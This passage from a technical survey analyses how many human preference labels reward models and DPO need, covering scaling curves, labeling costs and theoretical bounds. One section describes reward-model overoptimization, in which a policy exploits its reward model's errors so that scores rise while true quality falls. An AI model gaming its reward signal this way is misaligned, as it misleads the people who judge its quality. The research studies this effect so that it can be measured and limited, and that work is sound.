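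Without a ready-made reward model for a narrow goal, someone has to collect new labels to train one, but not necessarily 100,000. That figure comes from general datasets.

A model of one person's preferences can also start from a general model. He and colleagues gave language models one to eight of a person's earlier judgements and asked them to predict that person's later choices. In the best case, accuracy was 9.9 percentage points higher than for the same kind of model without personal examples. Gains were largest when the examples included the person's spoken reasons, which take longer to collect than the choice alone. They tested prediction and didn't train a generator on the results, but the experiment suggests that learning how someone differs from the average may take far fewer labels than learning their preferences from scratch.

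### Scarce expertise

Almost anyone can say which of two pictures they prefer, but far fewer people can say which of two database queries will return the right rows, or which of two proofs contains a mistake. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required annotators to have a degree in a relevant subject to judge science and mathematics answers, and work experience in software engineering to judge code. Those two categories make up 13,775 of the 40,476 samples. Another 8,063 required fluency in one of 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

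Specialists are hard to find and schedule. Lambert reports that buyers have to book mathematics and coding labelers weeks in advance. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest language models and could have used those as judges instead.

Tools reduce the need for specialists on some questions. The Skywork annotators could use search engines, have a language model run code to test it, and consult models that specialise in mathematics, but had to make the final decision themselves. When Liu and colleagues had people judge pairs again without language-model tools, the new labels matched the originals on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The original labelers had used such tools, so the comparison somewhat favours labeling with tools. For mathematics problems with a known answer, a program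 can check which response is correct and create the pair without a human label. Difficult questions that no program can check still need an expert, whether the trainer uses a reward model or DPO.

### Spreading the cost over many runs

The main argument for training a reward model is that people can reuse it on new prompts and with new policies. Liu and colleagues used the same reward models to tune two language models. With their best reward model, the average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.0 to 52.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. The labels came from a broad pool of public data, and people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs.

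Reusing a reward model doesn't always work, though. An older reward model in the same experiment raised Qwen's score to 45.9 but lowered Llama's to 31.6, below its score before reinforcement learning. A team that reuses a reward model still has to check that it suits the policy.

If a reward model takes N labels and a direct method takes n labels per run, the reward model requires fewer labels overall after N/n runs. With 100,000 labels for the reward model and HERO's 500 per direct run, that happens after 200 runs. If the reward model needs only 5,000 labels, it happens after 10. This assumes that one reward model covers all the runs and needs no new labels. A company building a general chatbot may come close to meeting these conditions, but someone who only wants an image of a blue rose in a vase does not.

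Labels for a direct method can sometimes be reused across runs too. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO on public comparisons that other teams had collected, and anyone can use the same pairs to tune another policy. But a stored pair covers only the two outputs that a person judged. When people judge a policy's own images during training, as in HERO, the next policy will produce different images, so the old judgements may be of little use for it. A reward model can score the new images, but its scores become less reliable as the images differ more from the ones people labeled.

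## How reward models improve as labels are added

Reward models tend to gain a similar amount each time the number of labels doubles, so the first 10,000 labels help far more than the next 10,000. Some reward models learn almost nothing below a certain number of labels, but researchers have found no number that is enough for every purpose. The most detailed learning curves come from experiments with simulated labels.

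### Curves from human labels

Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the labels, up to 64,000. At that rate, another five points would take about 1.5 million labels. Accuracy can't rise indefinitely, because it measures agreement with individual human choices. Labelers and researchers on that project agreed on 77% of pairs, and even a reward model that always predicted the majority's preference would be wrong whenever a labeler disagreed with the majority.

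In 2022 Anthropic's researchers measured accuracy on about 140,000 of their helpful-harmless comparisons, using reward models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They went through the data only once, so every pair was new to the model when it came up, and the accuracy halfway through a run is roughly what half the dataset would have given. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels. The trend was more regular for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the two together, and it was messier on some other data, including the Reddit summaries.

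Anthropic's reward models also picked the human favourite less often when both responses had high scores. The researchers give three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and their scores lie closer together. This is another reason a reward model may need new labels as the policy improves.

Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate when the last weekly batch of labels was added, and larger models were more accurate than smaller ones trained on a similar number of labels. However, each batch compared outputs from newer chat models, so the gains over time reflect both more labels and more recent ones. Meta's researchers expected a better reward model to lead directly to a better chat model, other things being equal. Testing that with people is expensive because someone has to judge every policy's outputs as well as label the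 training pairs.

### The 2,000-label threshold

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by simulating the human labelers. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and added no noise to the labels. They set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and used up to 90,000 to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because the gold model can score any output, they could check how much a policy had really improved.

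In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 labels. Above that number, they all improved with more labels, and larger models generally improved faster. The larger models did not need noticeably fewer labels to start improving, but according to the paper, this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of the experimental setup.

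One possible explanation was that 2,000 labels allow too few training steps. This was tested by training reward models for four passes over 2,000 labels, which takes as many steps as one pass over 8,000.

| Labels | Passes over the labels | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | – | 0.693 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

As a rough guide, a reward model with a loss of 0.686 is right 56% of the time, and one with a loss of 0.655 is right 64% of the time. This assumes that the model is equally confident about every pair and that its confidence matches how often it is right. The extra passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score that a policy reached, while four times as many labels raised it substantially.

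The threshold of 2,000 doesn't transfer directly to other projects. Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 human labels for a single robotics task, while InstructGPT's prompts cover a broad range of instructions. Noise in human labels would presumably raise the threshold, and starting from a better pretrained model might lower it.

### When the policy exploits the reward model

The KL penalty is meant to slow overoptimization, which can go so far that true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues studied overoptimization with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimization. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

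One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The reward model's own score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score had fallen to −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, and with 30,000 answers the gold score was back up to 0.55. Averages over many questions follow smooth curves, which the authors describe using the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence:

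$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimization improves quality, and β measures how strongly overoptimization reduces it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at 1 when d was 2 (a KL divergence of 4) and fall to zero when d was 4 (a KL divergence of 16). The authors chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

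They suggest two main causes. The first is error in the reward model's scores. Suppose a score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed. When the policy finds outputs that score one point higher, the true reward rises on average by only

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the error varies as much as the true reward does, half of each point gained in the reward model's score is real improvement. A more accurate reward model has a smaller error, so more of the gain is real. But this kind of error can only slow the rise in true quality, not make it fall. The authors attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

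For a reward model with a fixed size of 12 million parameters, more labels led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The paper also reports weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more labels. A KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early, although the paper cautions that this may depend on the settings used.

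The experiment measures only the reward model's errors relative to the gold model. It doesn't simulate the errors that arise when human labelers reward the wrong thing, as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers apparently did with copied summaries. Gao and colleagues also found no clean formula for how α and β change with the number of labels.

### A ceiling for a given number of labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much any policy can improve using a given number of labels. They treat the problem as choosing from a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor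 which responses would suit later prompts. The policy sees the labels and a prompt, then picks a suitable response. Its KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards can be at most K. The average gain Δ over that starting policy then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from K. The starting policy earns μ on average, and a standard inequality limits how far that average can move when the distribution changes by a KL divergence of K. For normally distributed rewards, the inequality gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

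The labels set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others, so picking an uncompared response earns μ on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses suit the current prompt, and even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than choose the best of them. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for choosing a response with average reward instead.

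The ceiling rises slowly because the best of a large group is only a little better than the best of a group a tenth its size. The table shows the ceiling when each response suits one prompt in 100 (p = 0.01) and K is large enough not to affect the result. It also shows the KL divergence needed to reach the ceiling and the number of answers per prompt at which best-of-n sampling would reach the same divergence.

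| Labels | Highest possible gain, in standard deviations | KL divergence needed | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.26 | 5.3 | about 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 | about 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 | about 54,000 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels raises the ceiling by 0.64 standard deviations, and the next 900,000 labels raise it by 0.55. If the developer allows a KL divergence of only 5, the ceiling is 3.16 standard deviations, and labels beyond about 7,400 don't raise it. Those extra labels could still help a real reward model get closer to the ceiling.

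In the formula, p and M appear only as a product. If each response suits a tenth as many prompts, the same ceiling requires ten times as many labels. For a single prompt, where every response is suitable and p is 1, 500 labels give the same ceiling as 50,000 labels with p = 0.01. This helps explain how HERO could work with 500 judgements on a task like the blue rose, and the explanation applies whether or not the method trains a reward model. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well labels generalize across prompts, and nobody has measured it for a real dataset of images or chatbot answers.

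The ceiling holds however the policy uses the labels, so it also applies to DPO on a fixed dataset. It doesn't cover labels collected during training, because the choice of later pairs can then depend on earlier labels.

Aouad and colleagues show that comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses allows a gain of roughly σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when the numbers are very large. The ceiling is about 1.4 times higher, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. The gap is wider at realistic sizes; with p = 0.01 and 100,000 labels, the formula for this method gives about 1.7 standard deviations, less than half the ceiling of 3.90, and their guarantee for finite datasets doesn't apply below 80,000 labels. Noisy labels lower the guaranteed gain but don't change the shape of the curve. The theory is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its height.

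### Testing the curve with 300,000 labels

The authors then checked whether real reward models follow that shape. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses from a small language model for each of 1,000 user prompts, which covered code, mathematics and many other topics. Pairing off the responses gave 300 labels per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 labels, increasing the number of labels by adding prompts.

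To test each reward model, the researchers generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and had the model pick the best of n. They tried many values of n and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all three model sizes, the √(log M) curves accounted for 97% to 99%. Reweighting the responses to imitate an ideal KL-penalised policy gave nearly the same results as picking the best of n. With simulated labeling noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the √(log M) curves accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation.

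A curve based on log M alone fitted the smallest model almost as well as one based on the square root of log M, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so these results don't firmly establish the square root. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 labels. With log M, every doubling of the labels brings the same gain, as in the human-label curves from OpenAI and Anthropic, while with the square root of log M the gain shrinks slowly. The experiment does rule out growth in proportion to the number of labels or to the square root of that number.

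On the √(log M) curve, 10,000 labels give about half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels, and 100,000 give about 85%. The curve fits closely enough that a flat stretch below 2,000 labels, like the one Gao and colleagues found, is unlikely in this data. The newer pretrained models may explain the difference, but the experiments differ in other ways too.

The researchers had the advantage of using gold scores to find the best n for each reward model. A team with only human labels lacks these scores and may optimize too little or too much. The researchers also picked from existing outputs and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

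### More prompts or more answers per prompt

In that experiment, 100,000 labels covered only about 333 prompts. The results of Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, suggest that spreading the labels over more prompts might have produced a better reward model. They trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions, using labels that recorded whether each solution was correct rather than human preferences. With 55,000 labels, for example, one could label five solutions to every question or 40 solutions to one question in eight. For the same total number of labels, training on more questions consistently produced reward models that were better at picking good solutions to new problems.

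The choice of pairs also matters. In an experiment with a simulated labeler, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports the same accuracy from 2,048 pairs as from 8,192. Each pair in the smaller set included the best of 16 responses generated for its prompt, while the larger set used only two responses per prompt. The simulated labeler can find the best of 16 without human effort, but a person would have to read them all, so labeling a quarter as many pairs would take more than a quarter of the work.

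### How the test changes the curve

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers. In each pair, the answer with more net votes was treated as the preferred one.

The results depended on the type of test. On tests containing answers with deliberate flaws, such as inserted factual errors or well-written but off-topic text, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the smallest model didn't improve on any of them. On tests of human or machine preference between open-ended answers, more data brought no clear improvement for models of any size, and the loss sometimes rose.

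Wang and colleagues suspect that their models and some of the tests favored different answers. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and language models that labeled the tests preferred longer answers. In the experiments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reward models did keep getting better at predicting human choices, but the test pairs came from the same labeling projects as the training pairs. More labels seem to improve predictions more reliably for the people who supply them than for anyone else.

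Later labels may also help less because reward models learn common patterns early and then improve mainly on the exceptions. In WorldPM's data, voters usually preferred the longer answer. Very early in training, the reward models were right on about 82% of the pairs where voters did so, and this hardly changed afterwards. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

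The researchers also had the reward models pick the best of 256 answers from a chatbot, then evaluated the chosen answers on two benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. On Alpaca Eval, the 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after training on 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, it kept improving until 10 million pairs, about 17 times as many.

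In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models, without the StackExchange data, on three public datasets of very different sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, some of the results were:

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting users' choices between chatbot answers | 63.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Picking the correct mathematics answer | 71.0% | 71.8% | 79.0% |
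| Picking the more harmless answer | 72.7% | 69.7% | 62.9% |
| Arena Hard score when picking the best of 64 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 72.4 |

The datasets differ in source and content as well as size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding labels. Trained annotators labeled the smallest dataset, HelpSteer2, and its publishers filtered it. The middle one, UltraFeedback, contains judgements from GPT-4. Still, 100,000 pairs of one kind predicted users' choices no better than 7,000 pairs of another, and the largest dataset gave the worst result on harmlessness. Without a description of the labels, their number is a poor predictor of a reward model's quality.

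### From a better reward model to a better policy

Hou and colleagues' experiments only partly support Meta's expectation that a better reward model would directly improve the policy. Their 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before PPO. PPO raised the average to 52.3 with a reward model of the same size and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter reward model. These gains were much smaller than those from having the reward model pick the best of several answers. As PPO continued, the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on most reasoning benchmarks levelled off. An imperfect reward model would produce this pattern, though Hou and colleagues say weaknesses in the training algorithm could also contribute.

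Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern in policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Enough labels to noticeably improve a small policy may therefore improve a large one only slightly.

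Hou and colleagues also agree with WorldPM about tests of taste. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, policies did better with the smaller reward model than with the larger one. They suggest the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preferences. The most direct test of how many labels a policy needs would be to tune policies by reinforcement learning against reward models trained on increasing numbers of human labels, but neither project did this.

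### How many labels a given goal requires

The formula from Aouad and colleagues can be turned around to give the smallest number of labels that could produce a chosen gain. For a gain of q standard deviations,

$$M \ge \frac{e^{q^2/2} - 1}{2p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad K \ge \frac{q^2}{2}$$

| Gain, in standard deviations | KL divergence needed | Labels if p = 0.1 | Labels if p = 0.01 | Labels if p = 0.001 |
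|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 450 | 4,500 | 45,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 15,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |

These are minimums for an idealised problem with normally distributed rewards, and real reward models would need more. But they show how strongly the number of labels needed depends on the goal. With p = 0.01, 100,000 labels are more than 20 times the minimum for a gain of 3 standard deviations, but too few for a gain of 4. Narrowing the range of prompts so that p rises to 0.1 lowers the minimum for a gain of 4 to 15,000 labels. If the developer keeps the KL divergence below 8, no number of labels is enough to reach a gain of 4.

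The number of labels a reward model needs depends on the required quality, the range of prompts and the amount of optimization. The claim that reward models typically require 100,000 labels specifies none of these. The human-label curves support diminishing returns, but the formulas that connect the number of labels to policy quality are based on simulated labels.

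## Direct methods and what theory says about their label needs

DPO fits the Bradley–Terry model to the same pairs that a reward model would train on, so removing the reward model doesn't by itself reduce the number of labels. In theory, the two methods need the same number of labels when they can represent the same preferences. When they can't, either method can perform better, but the results on label counts mostly favour training a reward model first.

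### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF. For a prompt x, it seeks the policy with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the policy can be any probability distribution, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

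The best policy multiplies each of the starting policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and one has a reward 0.2 higher. The better answer's probability rises from 50% to 55% with β = 1, and to 88% with β = 0.1.

To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

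$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

In RLHF, the reward model supplies r, but nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model because it is a sum over every possible output. PPO therefore approaches π* by generating outputs and adjusting. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction. Instead of finding the policy that is best for a given reward, they took a policy and worked out which reward it would be best for. They then put that reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two outputs. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both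 rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the labelled pairs. It is easy to compute because a language model gives a probability for any text. The term r̂ is the implicit reward, the score the policy itself assigns to an output.

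Suppose that, for one pair with β = 0.1, training has raised the log-probability of the chosen output by 2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as under the starting policy, and lowered that of the rejected output by 1, to about 37% of its original probability. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a gap of 0.3. The policy therefore predicts a 57% chance that a person would prefer the chosen output, and the loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 before training. For that prediction to reach 95%, the two changes in log-probability would have to differ by about 30. If each output is 100 tokens long, this takes an average change of only about 15% in the probability of each token.

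The derivation treats a whole output as a single choice. D3PO extends it to image generators, which build a picture over many steps.

### The same likelihood from the same labels

The DPO loss is identical to the reward model loss except for the source of the scores. A reward model produces each score with an added output layer, while DPO calculates it from the policy's probabilities. A set of 10,000 pairs contains 10,000 yes-or-no answers with either method, and skipping the reward model doesn't make those answers less noisy.

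Information theory seems to favour direct methods slightly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a reward model can lose information from the labels but can't add any. Sampling new outputs from the policy can't add any either, because the reward model scores them using only what it learned from the original labels. An ideal learner would therefore never need a separate reward model. Yet the paper also notes that training a reward model first often works better in practice, and much of the theory below tries to explain why.

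### Learning from ratings or local comparisons

KTO, a direct method that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains on single outputs that people have marked as good or bad, rather than on pairs as DPO does. Its loss draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Because each judgement covers only one output, there is no second β log Z(x) to cancel the first, so KTO has to compare the implicit reward with some other reference level. A good-or-bad mark carries at most one bit of information, the same as a choice between two outputs, so changing the format doesn't guarantee that fewer judgements will be enough.

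Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, do without the implicit reward as well. Their algorithm works in small steps:

1. Make a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Generate N pairs of outputs, each with one output from the current policy and one from the changed policy.
3. Have M people judge each pair, and convert the share of votes into an estimated reward gap by inverting the preference formula.
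4. Move the parameters towards the changed policy if it did better on average, or away from it if it did worse.

The method works when the environment responds randomly, as it might for a robot, where DPO's formula no longer holds. It also works with preference models other than Bradley–Terry, as long as the formula is known. For a policy with d parameters and tasks of H steps, Zhang and Ying prove that after T rounds the expected squared slope of the reward is at most of order

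$$d\left(\frac{H}{T} + H\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + d\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}\right)$$

A slope of zero means that no tiny change to the parameters would improve the policy, though a very different policy might still be better. People make T × N × M judgements in all. Halving the bound takes twice as many rounds, four times as many pairs per round and slightly more than four times as many people per pair, or about 32 times as many judgements. Doubling the number of parameters for the same target multiplies the judgements by about 256. These figures are upper limits, and the algorithm may need far fewer judgements, but they don't support the idea that avoiding a reward model saves labels.

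Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove a limit on how many comparisons people have to make when a learned reward supplies the scores. Their procedure keeps track of every reward function that is still consistent with people's answers. When the learning algorithm needs a score for a new output and these functions all give it roughly the same score, the procedure returns a score without asking anyone. Otherwise, people compare the output with a fixed baseline several times, and the procedure removes the reward functions that don't fit their answers.

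The number of human comparisons is then at most about

$$\frac{d_{\mathcal{R}}^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

where d_R measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, α is the smallest slope of the preference curve, and g is the size of the scoring errors that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The number of outputs the algorithm tries doesn't appear. That is a clear advantage over having people judge every output during training, as some image methods do, but it isn't a comparison with DPO, which also trains on a limited set of labels.

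### When both routes give the same policy

Any language model can score an output by summing the log-probabilities it assigns to the output's tokens. Suppose a reward model could represent exactly the scoring rules that policies define in this way. Fitting the reward model would then amount to choosing a policy, and reinforcement learning would only recover that policy.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, in this case, RLHF and direct training produce the same policy. The first version of their theorem assumes perfect optimization at both stages and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. A second version restores the reference policy and gives the same result for DPO, provided the policy network can represent the best-fitting policies. Both versions hold for any number of labels and any choice of pairs, so under these conditions DPO and RLHF benefit equally from the same labels.

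*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks that can represent neither the true reward nor the best policy. With unlimited labels, RLHF and DPO still perform equally well if their classes of functions match. An online version of DPO, which collects labels on the policy's own outputs, can beat both.

### Error bounds from the number of features

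*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the reward and the policy differ in complexity. It measures a policy's error as how far its average true reward falls below the highest average any policy could achieve, without subtracting a KL penalty.

Their analysis assumes a fixed dataset of n labels, finite sets of prompts and outputs, Bradley–Terry preferences and true rewards between 0 and 1. The reward model is a weighted sum of d_R fixed features of the prompt and output. The policy is log-linear, meaning the probability of an output is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P fixed features. All features and weights are bounded.

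| Case | RLHF error | DPO error |
|---|---|---|
| True reward fits the features, exact optimization | $O(\beta K) + \tilde\Theta\left(\sqrt{d_R/n}\right)$ | $O(\beta K) + \Theta\left(d_P/(\beta n)\right)$ |
| True reward fits the features, t steps of optimization | As above, plus $O\left((1-1/n)^t + e^{-t}/\beta\right)$ | As above, plus $O\left((1-\beta/n)^t/\beta\right)$ |
| True reward doesn't fit the features, exact optimization | First case, plus $O(\epsilon)$ | First case, plus $O(\beta D)$ |

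K is the KL divergence of the truly best policy from the starting policy. O marks an upper bound, and Θ marks a rate that is both an upper and a lower bound in the worst case, up to constants. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. The formulas also omit factors that grow when the labelled pairs contain little information about some of the features.

In the first two cases, Nika and colleagues assume that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the reward features. For DPO, the starting policy must also be log-linear, the policy features must be rich enough to express the reward features, and n must exceed a threshold that rises as β falls. The second case also requires that the outputs in each pair have different features and that the matrix of policy features have full column rank. The extra terms in the second case shrink exponentially with further optimization, so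 they affect computing time more than the number of labels needed.

In DPO, a large β keeps the policy too close to its starting point, while a small β magnifies the error from having few labels. The best compromise is a β of order √(d_P/n), which gives an error of the same order. RLHF can use a β close to zero when tuning the policy, because its error from having few labels doesn't depend on β. The comparison then depends on the number of features. With 100 reward features, 1,000 policy features and a target error of 0.1, RLHF would need about 10,000 labels and DPO about 100,000, ignoring constants and coverage factors.

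If β stays fixed and both methods have d features, DPO's label term becomes smaller than RLHF's as the number of labels, n, grows, because it falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. With β = 0.1, DPO's term is smaller above about 100 labels per feature. The researchers conclude that DPO does better on large datasets, while RLHF does better when there are fewer labels than features, as is usual for language models. The second conclusion has weaker support, because the DPO formula only applies once n is large enough.

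Comparing the formulas also has a more basic problem when the features are the same. In that model, fitting the reward and fitting the DPO policy are the same regression problem, and Shi and colleagues note that both require the same number of labels. If RLHF then uses the same β and optimizes perfectly, it arrives at the same policy as DPO. The formulas must then differ because of the methods of proof and the worst cases considered, so Nika and colleagues' results are most informative when the numbers of features differ.

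DPO has the advantage in the third case, where the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of reward features by up to ε. The RLHF bound then contains an extra 2ε that no number of labels removes. DPO's extra term depends on D, the divergence between the best log-linear policy and the ideal KL-penalised one, and a developer can shrink that term by lowering β as labels accumulate. But this relies on the policy being able to represent what the reward model can't. Nika and colleagues assume that the ideal KL-penalised policy is log-linear, which makes D zero.

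### When one network is too limited

Shi and colleagues study limited networks more generally, without requiring weighted sums of features. They assume unlimited labels and perfect optimization, so any gap comes from what the networks can represent. Unlike Nika and colleagues, they include the KL penalty when they measure quality, because both methods aim to maximise the penalised reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
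|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods reach it | DPO reaches it; RLHF may not |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not | Either can do better; they tie if their classes match |

When the policy model is too limited to represent the optimal policy, RLHF has an advantage over DPO. Given an accurate reward, RLHF searches the available policies for the one with the highest reward, while DPO picks the one whose implicit rewards best predict people's choices. Because a limited policy has to make mistakes somewhere, the policy that predicts choices best may not produce the best outputs. Collecting fresh labels on the policy's own outputs doesn't always fix this. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO still falls short, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective closer to RLHF's.

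When the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimizes the wrong reward, while DPO can fit the labels directly with the more capable policy.

The researchers tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using another model as the true judge. When they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF with a perfect reward did better than online DPO. Online DPO did better when they limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. With both limited, RLHF did worse than online DPO, which they attribute to the weakness of the reward model. These small experiments with deliberately limited networks confirm that the effects can occur in language models, but don't show which effect is stronger in a typical project.

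### A simple reward with a complicated best policy

Shi and colleagues also argue that DPO faces a harder learning problem even when neither network is too limited, because a reward model scores a finished output, while a language model has to choose each token before the rest of the output exists.

In a simple hypothetical case, a model writes two-word replies, picking one of 1,000 opening words and then a polite or rude closing word. People care only about the closing word, so a polite reply has a reward of 1 and a rude one has a reward of 0. A reward model has to learn one number, the value of politeness.

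The best policy is more complicated because some openings usually lead to politeness and others don't. The table applies the formula for π* with β = 1 to three of the openings.

| Opening | Chance of a polite ending before tuning | After tuning | Factor for the polite ending | Factor for the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear" | 90% | 96% | 1.07 | 2.55 |
| "Hello" | 50% | 73% | 1.46 | 1.86 |
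| "Look" | 10% | 23% | 2.32 | 1.17 |

The last two columns give the factor by which the best policy multiplies each probability, before a final rescaling that is the same for all openings. In every row the two factors multiply to 2.72, because all polite replies have the same reward. But the policy has to split that increase differently for each opening. It makes "Dear" much more common and "Look" only slightly more common, although the opening itself doesn't affect the reward. With 1,000 openings, the best policy can require 1,000 different adjustments.

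Those adjustments contain no extra information about human taste, because they can all be calculated from the value of politeness and the starting policy. Reinforcement learning approximates them by generating replies and scoring them, without further labels. If DPO treats the adjustments as separate unknowns, it has to estimate them from human choices.

In longer outputs, the probability of each token has to reflect the expected value of everything that might follow. Shi and colleagues show that this value depends on both the reward and the starting policy's probabilities, so the best policy can depend on nearly all the features even when the reward depends on only a few.

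### How many labels simplicity can save

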